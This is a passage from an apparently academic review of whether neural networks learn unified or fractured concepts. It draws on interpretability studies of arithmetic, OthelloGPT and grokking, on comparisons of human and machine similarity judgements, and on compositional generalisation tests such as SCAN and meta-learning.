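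One weakness of the analogy is that a network that must draw only one skull gains little from a general rule about skulls, because storing the two halves separately works just as well. A language model, however, has to use addition in many settings, and one shared method may be the easiest way to handle them all. Huh and colleagues make this argument about task generality. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on more examples might unify a fractured concept, and they suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to test this. They also note that language models differ in design from their small networks, in some ways that might already reduce fracture.

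Gradient descent does not always entangle representations, even in small networks. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compares recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and carry information forward, on a task that requires inferring hidden quantities from a series of observations. A network with all its weights trained kept the quantities separate, while one with only the connections into and out of a fixed interior trained mixed them up as evidence accumulated.

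The best-known sign of fracture in a language model is GPT-3's answers to a counting question. Kumar and colleagues told the model that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things they had. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for stationery and for animals, although addition should not depend on what is being counted.

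Six answers are too few to show whether GPT-3 had two separate adding procedures or a single procedure that received a distorted input when the words were about animals. The two explanations call for different repairs. Training on more sums about animals might correct the faulty procedure without changing the other, whereas a better way of reading numbers would help with every kind of object.

GPT-4 answers the question correctly for every kind of object that Kumar and colleagues tried. They say this may be evidence that the concept has become unified, but acknowledge that better coverage could have the same effect. With enough practice, a model with a separate adding procedure for each of twenty kinds of object would give the same answers as a model with one procedure. A researcher could tell the two apart by disrupting the procedure the model uses for pencils and checking whether it can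 still count chickens, or by teaching it a new way of adding with pencils and checking whether it uses that method for other objects.

Newer failures raise the same problem. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, but made mistakes every time when drawing an ape doing the same. Kumar and colleagues infer that the model had a procedure for adding thumbs but couldn't apply it to apes. They may be right, but pictures of altered human hands are probably more common than pictures of altered ape hands, so a lack of training examples would explain the failure equally well. Choosing between these explanations requires examining the network's internals, which researchers have done for simpler tasks.

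### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of several language models that do arithmetic. They found many units that each follow a simple rule of thumb, such as responding when a number lies within a certain range. Each rule slightly raises the probability of some answers, and together the rules usually pick out the right one. The researchers found neither a store of memorised sums nor the column-by-column method that children learn.

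*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, at around 92. Another works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, which gives 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

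Kumar and colleagues count both studies as evidence of fracture, and the estimate does look fractured. But the model reuses the last-digit pathway. Lindsey and colleagues found the same units for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" active in texts that contain no explicit sum, for instance where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. One would expect this if the concept were encoded once and used wherever it applies.

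Rules of thumb can also generalise well. Combining a rough estimate with the correct last digit gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. The method should therefore work for pairs of numbers the model has never seen together, and begin to fail when the numbers are so large that the estimate is too rough. Its wrong answers should then tend to be off by a multiple of ten. Predictions like these let researchers test whether a circuit explains a model's failures, which they can't do with a description of the circuit alone.

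### Othello boards, taxi routes and orbits

The board game Othello provides a clearer test of whether a network has a general rule. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a player captures a straight line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer only on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board. They then trained probes, small programs meant to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to identify what was on each square.

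The probes' accuracy depended on how the discs were classified. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple probes that had to tell black discs from white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that had to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's were right 99% of the time. The second classification suits the task because the rules are the same for both players. A researcher who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board.

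Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity to correspond to a different board, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on that board. The model therefore used this information to predict moves.

The network represents the board tidily, but its rules for updating the board are fragmented. A 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, describes many rules that each apply to one place. For example, when a move is made to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks the next three squares in that row as the opponent's. A person needs only one capture rule for the whole board. A move can capture discs along a single line in 960 ways, counting every possible starting square, direction and length of line, and a network could in principle learn each of them separately. Millions of games give the network enough practice at all 960 to play legally almost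 all the time without the general rule.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised tests of such implicit world models that don't require looking inside the network. The tests rely on the fact that different histories can lead to the same situation. For example, two taxi routes that end at the same junction with the same destination should allow the same next turns. If a model permits a turn after one route but rules it out after the other, it has no consistent map. The model should also be able to distinguish routes that end in different places.

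Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always suggested a legal next turn and usually found a valid route, but did poorly on tests of consistency. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from one model's directions, it included streets that do not and could not exist, such as roads that pass over other roads. The models also performed badly when given detours. When a model was forced to take a wrong turn at about 1% of steps, its share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

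This is strong evidence that a model can predict well without a coherent map, and that lacking one does harm when conditions change. It is weaker evidence about why the map was missing. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on random choices recovered the underlying world better than models trained on sensible choices. An Othello model trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games leave out many of the positions that define the rules. More varied data improved the implicit world model without changing how the networks form representations.

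In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then gave it some additional training to predict the force acting on each planet. A model that had picked up Newton's law of gravity should learn this easily, because the law determines both the paths and the forces. Instead, the predicted forces followed a formula that made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them, so people can also lack the deeper concept. The study shows that the model's success on the original task was little indication of what it could transfer to a related one.

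### Networks that find a general method

Other inspections have found general methods where one might have expected a patchwork. The best-understood example is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. With the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered the training pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

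By examining the weights, they worked out the method that the network had learned. It treats each number as an angle on a circle. For a chosen whole number k, the numbers a and b become the angles

A = 2πka/113 and B = 2πkb/113

The network then combines the sines and cosines of these angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Each possible answer c also has an angle, C, and receives the score cos(A + B − C). The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. If k is 1, a neighbouring wrong answer scores 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. If k is 52, the same wrong answer scores −0.97. The network adds up the scores for a few values of k, so the correct answer's total is clearly higher than any other.

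Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the network's activity, which ruined the answers only when they removed the parts the method used. They also found that the general method had been growing gradually before accuracy jumped. The jump came when training, helped by a penalty on large weights, cleared away the memorised answers. According to Kumar and colleagues, the process depends on the right penalty and amount of data, so it may not happen reliably in large models that learn many skills at once.

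The result still counts against a simple version of the fracture hypothesis, because ordinary gradient descent with a fixed target replaced memorised individual answers with one method for every case. It also shows that a representation can be general without being humanlike, although the representation thesis tends to link the two. The network generalises perfectly to unseen pairs, but it adds by multiplying cosines, which hardly anyone does.

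Language models provide an example closer to human concepts. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied rules of the kind that standard networks have often failed to learn, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A model might see "cat, dog, cat" and "sun, tree, sun", followed by "lamp, key", and have to supply "lamp". They found three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text:

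- Early heads replace the words with something like variables, so that "cat, dog, cat" becomes A, B, A.
- Middle heads continue the pattern of variables, which gives A as the next item.
- Late heads look up the word that A stands for in the current example, which is "lamp".

To test whether these heads were responsible for the model's answers, Yang and colleagues copied their activity from an example that followed one rule into an example that followed another. The answers changed as predicted. The mechanism resembles Smolensky's roles and fillers, but it emerged from ordinary training on text, whereas Smolensky designed his patterns by hand and doubted that the learning rules of his time could find them. The results cover only short, simple patterns, and don't show that the same model uses variables in long arguments or arithmetic word problems.

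### Concepts as directions

Much of the work on larger models assumes that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activity. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the idea a simple form and connects it to roles and fillers. If an input involves the concepts C₁ to Cₙ, each with its own pattern of numbers, the network's activity h is their sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

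In an early example, subtracting the pattern for "man" from the pattern for "king" and adding the pattern for "woman" gives a result close to the pattern for "queen", as if one direction represented the difference in gender wherever it occurred. This would be a unified concept in the sense of Kumar and colleagues. But how often such analogies work depends heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues report that one well-known set of word patterns solved 75% of them in an early test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

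Researchers have found directions in modern language models for sentiment, truthfulness, places, dates and many other concepts. Some of these directions affect what a model does. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers focused more on the bridge. Such results are strong evidence that large models contain more than disconnected fragments.

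These results don't show that every concept has its own direction. Lee and colleagues describe models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. A circle suits the week, which begins again after Sunday, so these shapes are not necessarily defects. A comparison of relations between words in two language models is more telling. It found a clear direction for relations whose members often occur together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. Here, coverage seems to determine the quality of the representation, as it did in the copying network.

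### When one kind of "good" affects another

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) traced a conceptual confusion in language models from the models' behaviour to their internal activity and back. They asked whether models separate three kinds of "good": a morally good deed, a grammatical sentence and a valuable object. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People judged the two qualities almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between their moral and grammatical ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

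Many models' grammar ratings depended partly on morality. The correlation between the two was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and still 0.39 in the 72-billion-parameter version. On a scale from −10 to 10, the smaller model gave the grammar of a sentence about paying for clean water with retirement savings an average rating of 9.29. A grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop got −3.77. When a second set of sentences mentioned an object, such as a watch, in the background of each action, many models rated the object as less valuable if the action was immoral. Moral ratings, by contrast, closely matched people's and hardly depended on grammar or price.

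Cho and colleagues then found directions for the three kinds of value in the models' internal activity. The moral and grammatical directions overlapped in many models, as did the moral and economic ones. To test whether the overlap affected the answers, they reversed the moral direction while a model was rating prices. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between its ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Grammar ratings improved too, while ratings unrelated to value, such as those of animal size, did not change. This is much better evidence than the overlap alone, because changing the supposed cause reduced the error.

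It also shows that an entangled representation does not always lead to a wrong answer. Asking the models to reason step by step before giving a rating largely removed the effect. Of 11 models that had confused morality with grammar, none still did so to a significant degree, and of 19 that had confused morality with price, only four did. The weights were unchanged, but the extra reasoning presumably let the models attend to grammar or price separately, so the failure depended on both the representations and how the models used them. Giving the models a few sample ratings helped much less and often strengthened the confusion.

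The study only weakly supports the scale thesis. Parameter count did not predict the amount of entanglement, and models from the same family tended to be similar, which suggests that training methods matter more. The largest closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed no significant confusion in their ratings, but related embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into lists of numbers, still did. Cho and colleagues think that the large models may contain the same overlap and correct for it before giving a rating.

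### From a circuit to a cause

Inspecting a network can establish a cause of its output, in a limited sense. The studies of Othello, clock addition, word patterns and value all changed a network's output by altering its internal activity, as Freiesleben requires. A probe alone is weaker evidence because it may detect information that the network never uses.

Looking inside networks is not enough to explain the generalisation gap, because the gap is a difference between machines and people. Nobody has mapped how a brain adds 36 and 59 in as much detail as researchers have for a network. People may also combine estimates with memorised facts, and if they do, relying on a collection of rules of thumb would not distinguish a network from a person. Researchers compare networks with a textbook algorithm or with their own idea of a clean concept, and people may not match either.

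Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, points out that different internal mechanisms can agree both on all the observed data and on the results of every intervention on things outside the network. He argues that ordinary training, which rewards only correct predictions, does little to favour the mechanism with separate, editable parts. His argument is theoretical, and the clock-addition network shows that other pressures, such as a penalty on large weights, can favour such a mechanism.

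The counting example suggests a way to test whether fracture causes failures. Before asking a model any questions, a researcher could measure how much of its machinery for adding pencils it also uses for chickens, planets and a hundred other things. If fracture does cause failures, the model should do worst on the objects that share the least machinery with pencils, even among objects that are equally common in its training data. If the errors depend on how common the objects are and not on how much machinery they share, coverage would be the better explanation.

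## Comparing machine and human judgements of similarity

### The odd-one-out task

Researchers can ask people and networks the same questions and compare the answers, although no one can record a person's concepts unit by unit. A common test shows three pictures, known as a triplet, and asks which one is least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) explains that this works better than asking for ratings because people don't have to interpret a rating scale in the same way, or even be able to say how similar two things are.

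Most of these studies use THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and over 12,000 online participants have judged 4.7 million of them. An algorithm estimates the rest by giving each object a list of numbers and adjusting the lists until objects that people tend to group together have similar lists. The resulting map of similarities has 66 dimensions, most of them easy to name. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists them, including "food-related", "animal-related", "white" and "tubular".

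People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out. Nearly everyone would remove the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. The researchers who collected the choices had 25 people judge each of 1,000 triplets, and calculated that even a perfect predictor, which always gave the most popular answer, would match individual answers only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

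A vision network doesn't need to answer a question, because researchers can work out a choice from its representations. Each picture produces a list of numbers inside the network. The researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a network gives these values for a parrot, a cat and a birdcage:

- parrot and cat: 0.5
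- parrot and birdcage: 0.6
- cat and birdcage: 0.2

The parrot and the birdcage are the closest pair in the network's representation, so its odd one out is the cat. A person who thinks of the parrot and the cat as animals would pick the birdcage, which would count as a disagreement. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which it agrees with people.

Researchers can also turn the similarities into probabilities:

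P(cat is the odd one out) = e^(0.6/T) / (e^(0.5/T) + e^(0.6/T) + e^(0.2/T))

The constant T controls how often the less likely answers occur. If T is 0.1, the probabilities are 72% for the cat, 27% for the birdcage and 1% for the parrot. Unlike a single answer, these probabilities show how close the choice is.

The example also shows that similarity depends on the criterion. A parrot is like a cat because both are animals, but it goes with a birdcage because people find them in the same place. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* therefore used separate versions of the task, in which people judged objects by appearance, function or where they would find them. The standard task lets participants choose the criterion.

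The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements break the rules of distance, an objection that *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recalls. Distance is the same in both directions, but people tend to judge North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. If Tversky was right, a map that represents similarity as distance only approximates human concepts, so a network could differ from the map without differing from people.

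### What makes a vision network's judgements more human

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the odd-one-out choices of many vision networks with people's. How often a network agreed with people was almost unrelated to its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs (the correlation was 0.099). The number of weights made no difference either, and networks with different designs but the same training objective agreed with people about equally often.

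The training objective, the measure of error that training reduces, mattered much more. Networks with the same design scored substantially differently when trained with different objectives. For example, some methods train a network to represent two altered versions of one photograph similarly. Methods that also pushed the representations of different photographs apart matched people better than those that didn't, despite doing worse on ImageNet.

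Training data also affected how closely the networks matched people's similarity judgements. The closest networks had learned from pictures paired with text, or from a very large and varied set of labelled photographs. But the picture-and-text networks all matched people about equally well, although their datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore suspected that larger datasets alone would not close the remaining gap.

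To measure that gap, they multiplied each network's representations by a table of weights fitted to human choices, then tested the result on new pictures. After this limited change, the best networks reached 60–61.5%, compared with 64% for a map made directly from human choices and a ceiling of 67%. That is about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling, so these networks contained most of the information needed to predict people's choices.

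Sorting the triplets by the dimension that people seemed to use showed that networks captured animals and food well, but sports-related and royal objects less well. The networks with the broadest training data did much better than the rest on sports objects, so gaps in training data probably explain part of this weakness.

Fitting the representations to human choices makes it harder to tell which network is most like a person. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision networks to the human data and used each to generate artificial answers. They then refitted all 20 to those answers and checked whether the network that had produced them scored highest. With 4.2 million triplets, it did in fewer than 80% of simulations, and with 100,000 triplets in fewer than half. The human mind isn't even among the candidates in a real comparison, so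 a high score after fitting is weak evidence that a network organises objects as people do.

### Does size still make no difference?

Later studies of vision mostly support the finding that objectives and data matter more than size. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares training objectives in networks with the same design, training data and random starting weights. Networks trained to reproduce a language model's representations matched human similarity judgements better than those trained to name categories. The researchers suggest that fixed category labels discard relations between scenes that people use when they judge similarity.

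Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarities in each of 162 vision networks into 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred in other networks. Networks with more widely shared dimensions predicted human choices better (a correlation of 0.76). This fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a common model of reality. But a network's number of weights was barely correlated with how widely shared its dimensions were (0.08), and training on a larger version of ImageNet made no difference. The dimensions peculiar to one network also contributed as much to its similarities as the shared ones did, so the convergence was far from complete.

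According to *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), networks predict recorded activity in the visual cortex better as computing power and the number of training images grow, but the gains shrink at larger scales. Adding weights helps less than adding computing power or images, and it stops helping sooner.

Larger language models tend to align better with human judgements of similarity, though size may not be the cause. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two words was more similar to a third. They built a map from each model's answers and compared it with the human one. The correlation between alignment and the number of weights was 0.45. When they considered all the models' features together, the width of the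 models' layers was still a significant predictor of alignment, but total size was not. Width is part of what makes a model large, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from size.

The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, which is further training in following requests. This might have improved the models' concepts (their competence) or only their ability to answer the question (their performance). A test that relies on a model's answers can't easily separate the two.

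### The same choice for different reasons

Two systems can agree on the odd one out while relying on different features. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in VGG-16, a network trained to label photographs. They calculated its choices on 20 million triplets and used those choices to build a map with the same method as for people.

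The similarities in the human and network maps had a correlation of 0.55. People's dimensions mostly concerned what things are, such as animals or food, whereas many of the network's concerned how things look, or mixed the two. The network dimension that best matched the human "animal" dimension was low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and wire mesh. The researchers then removed one dimension at a time to see which had most influenced each choice. A sizeable share of the network's choices matched people's but depended on different kinds of features.

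This finding is more useful than a low overall score because it suggests where the network should fail. If the network treats cages as a sign of animals, it should make more mistakes on empty cages and on animals in unusual places. Mahner and Muttenthaler's team altered colours, shapes and backgrounds and found that the dimensions mostly changed as expected. But the representation thesis also needs mismatches with human dimensions to predict errors on a new task, which the team did not test.

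Networks differ from one another, as well as from people, in how they organise objects. VGG-16 relied more than people on appearance, but two models that handle language relied on it less. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices each from GPT-3.5, which was given descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision, which was given pictures. Both models' maps had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles, as people's do. But colour, shape and texture were less prominent than in the human map, and the models had separate dimensions for narrow categories such as headwear and livestock.

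Measured alignment also depends on how researchers obtain the similarities. In Du and colleagues' tests of Qwen2-VL, a small open vision-language model, similarities based on the model's answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while those calculated from its internal activity correlated at 0.42. For the language model Llama 3.1, the figures were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. Low alignment inside a model may therefore mean that the researchers measured the wrong activity rather than that the model lacks the concept.

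### Categories and typicality in language models

Concepts have an internal structure as well as boundaries. People agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but consider robins more typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models capture both the boundaries and the typicality. They used people's ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from psychology experiments in the 1970s.

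To compare category boundaries, Shani and colleagues took the items' representations from more than 40 models and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that looks for compact clusters. They scored how well the groups matched human categories, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for a perfect match. The models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times larger. In one model they tracked through training, most of the agreement emerged early.

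One test of typicality measured how close a model's representation of each item, such as "robin", was to its representation of the category name, such as "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings of how typical the items were was below 0.2. BERT did better, at 0.38. The models' input layers matched people's ratings better than the layers that best separated the categories.

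These results show that the models' representations don't place typical items especially close to category names, but the models could still store information about which items are typical in another form. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) instead examined representations that models formed while working out a concept from context, and found that these predicted human judgements well. Shani and colleagues used fixed prompts and could not include closed models such as GPT-5, whose representations are not public.

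### How to measure compression

A category saves memory by treating different things alike, but it also loses detail. "Bird" covers thousands of species, and knowing that something is a bird doesn't reveal which one it is. Shani and colleagues combined these two effects in one score, L, where a lower value means a more efficient set of categories:

L = complexity + distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group provides about which item it is. If N items fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, then

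complexity = log₂ N − (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …)/N

Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The researchers set the weight of distortion in the full formula to 1.

As an example, suppose a model arranges four animals along a line, with the robin at 1, the sparrow at 2, the penguin at 6 and the bat at 7. The possible groupings include:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
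|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Three birds together, bat alone | 0.81 | 3.5 | 4.31 |
| Robin with sparrow, penguin with bat | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The most efficient grouping puts the penguin with the bat. The human category "bird" scores worse because the penguin is far from the other birds on this line. But the category is still useful because it lets people infer that a penguin has feathers and lays eggs.

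Shani and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. The groups that k-means found in the models' representations always scored lower than the human categories, which also varied more internally. They concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people keep details that help them reason flexibly.

However, the comparison favours the models. The distances in the formula come from a network's representations, and k-means searches for groups with low distortion in those same distances, whereas people formed their categories without regard to them. A fairer test would also measure distortion using distances based on human similarity judgements, which might place the penguin much closer to the robin.

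The link to flexible reasoning is also untested. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between compression scores and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. If compression harms generalisation, MMLU doesn't detect the harm, perhaps because the test mostly covers familiar material.

### From similarity to learning

In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) asked more directly whether networks with human-like representations also generalise like people. They used two learning tasks with THINGS pictures. In one, 91 people assigned each of 120 pictures to one of two cartoon dinosaurs and were then told whether they were right. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In the other, 82 people chose between two pictures 60 times and then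 saw how many points each was worth. No picture appeared twice, so participants had to apply what they had learned to new objects every time.

The researchers then took representations of the same pictures from 86 pretrained networks. For each network, they trained a simple linear model on the pictures and answers that a participant had seen so far, and used it to predict the participant's next answer. They measured how well these predictions matched the participant's choices, including mistakes.

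All but one of the networks predicted people's choices better than chance, and the best learned the tasks as well as people did. Versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, filled the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the points task. Some even predicted people's choices better than the features that defined the hidden rules did.

Networks predicted human choices better if they were larger (a correlation of 0.48) or trained on more images (0.52). The result for size contradicts Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding. Demircan and colleagues suggest that learning tasks demand more of a representation than similarity judgements do. But the networks differed in many ways at once, so these correlations can't isolate the effect of size.

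How well alignment predicts human-like learning depends heavily on the kind of alignment. A network's odd-one-out accuracy correlated moderately with its fit to human learning (0.54, or 0.61 after fitting the representations to human similarity choices). Some link was bound to appear, because the tasks used the same pictures and the hidden rules came from the human similarity map. With a separate set of similarity judgements, the correlation fell to 0.35. A test of fine visual differences showed no correlation with fit to human learning, and a measure of whether networks rely on the same parts of a picture as people do correlated negatively with it (−0.48).

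Demircan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using networks of matching sizes trained on the same pictures. Some learned to match pictures with captions, and others to match altered versions of a single picture. The caption-trained networks predicted people's choices better, although the others were closer to the human similarity map. Captions may provide extra information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. It does show that a network with a more human-like map doesn't always learn more like a person. Retraining networks to be more human-like, including on similarity judgements, also didn't consistently improve their predictions of people's choices.

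The study tested only a mild kind of novelty, using new pictures of ordinary objects and rules that followed dimensions people already use. Since the best networks did as well as people, there was little generalisation gap to explain. Human-like representations might matter more when the surroundings change, and Studdiford and colleagues cite earlier work that links alignment with better out-of-distribution generalisation. But *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes the benefits as task-dependent, since alignment helps find related images but may harm classification.

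Results were similarly mixed for the language models that Studdiford and colleagues tested. Alignment correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult problems, but at only 0.36 with scores on a test of multistep reasoning. They also tested GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, but several open models with much lower scores had more human-like similarity maps. A model can therefore become much better at solving problems without organising everyday objects more as people do.

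## Tests of recombining familiar parts

### SCAN and the verb "jump"

A similarity map shows which things a network treats alike, but not whether the network can combine them in new ways. To test compositional generalisation, researchers leave certain combinations of familiar parts out of the training data and ask for them later. The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). A network reads a command in simple English and has to write out the matching sequence of actions. For example:

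- "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP
- "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

SCAN's 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with one correct answer. LTURN is a left turn, and "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for machine translation, in 180 configurations. The results depended heavily on which commands they left out of training:

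| Commands left out | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The random test was easy because the parts of each new command also appeared in many training commands. A network trained on only 4% of all commands still got about 93% of the new ones right. In the length test, some of the errors came from ending the output at the wrong point. When the researchers gave the best network the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose to 60.2%.

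The "jump" test comes closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity. The networks had been trained on "jump" only on its own, about 10,000 times, and had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but they couldn't carry out "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left", probably because they had also learned from commands such as "walk left" where a left turn belongs in a sequence.

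The networks' internal activity shows a matching flaw, in that the code for "jump" is unlike those for other commands. Lake and Baroni compared the codes by cosine similarity, which is at most 1. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) also links the failure to this lack of similarity, since a network can't treat a new verb like the familiar ones if its codes don't reflect what the verbs have in common.

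The networks represented "jump" separately from the other verbs because of their training data. In networks trained on a random selection of commands, the representation of "jump" was close to those of the other verbs. Adding training commands that combined "jump" with other words also raised accuracy on the remaining combinations to 38.3% with eight such commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32, though a learner that had grasped the rule would not have needed 32 examples.

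High accuracy didn't always mean that a network had learned the rule. One network that had mastered most "turn left" commands could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that the SCAN benchmark doesn't always test the kind of generalisation it was meant to, and that networks that do well on it may do badly at turning the actions back into commands.

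The problem also occurred outside SCAN. Lake and Baroni taught an English–French network the invented adjective "daxy" using the sentence "I am daxy", then tested the word in eight other constructions, such as "you are not daxy". The network translated one correctly. It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training. *-CFQ* (2020) reports a larger test based on questions to a database. More training data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but the task remained difficult at every training-set size.

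### Practice on 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni later tried to teach a network the skill of recombining words, instead of hoping that it would emerge. They call their method meta-learning for compositionality and describe it in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Training consists of 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language. Four words in each language stand for coloured discs, and three stand for operations on them. In the language that the researchers later used to compare the network with people:

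- "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue.
- "fep" repeats the preceding disc three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" places the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one first works out "wif blicket dax" and then swaps the result with "lug", which gives blue, green, red, green.

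The network is a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. In each episode, it receives 14 examples and answers up to ten new questions about the same language. Words change their meaning from one episode to the next, so memorising what "dax" means doesn't help, and the network has to infer the meaning from the examples. After training, the researchers fix the weights and present a new language.

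Twenty-five people studied the same 14 examples and answered correctly 80.7% of the time, while the network scored 82.4%. On questions whose answers were longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the network's training, at roughly the rate people make them. The network from the best training run made no errors on this test when it always gave its most probable answer.

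The method also solved the "jump" test. A transformer trained in the ordinary way got 99.27% of these commands wrong, while another trained by meta-learning got 0.22% wrong. The researchers had repeatedly swapped the meanings of words during meta-learning, and they needed a little knowledge of the task's structure to decide which words to swap. This result shows that a transformer can learn to recombine verbs, but that ordinary training hadn't taught it to. The method still failed on every command in the length test.

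### Has the network learned rules?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argued that it hasn't. Lake and Baroni had tested their network on 200 languages that it hadn't seen in training. The paper found that 179 of these used a set of operations that had already occurred together in training, ignoring the particular words and colours. The network might have memorised common sets of operations and learned only to match new words to them. The network also made odd mistakes. In one language, it got only 41% of the questions right, partly because it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice".

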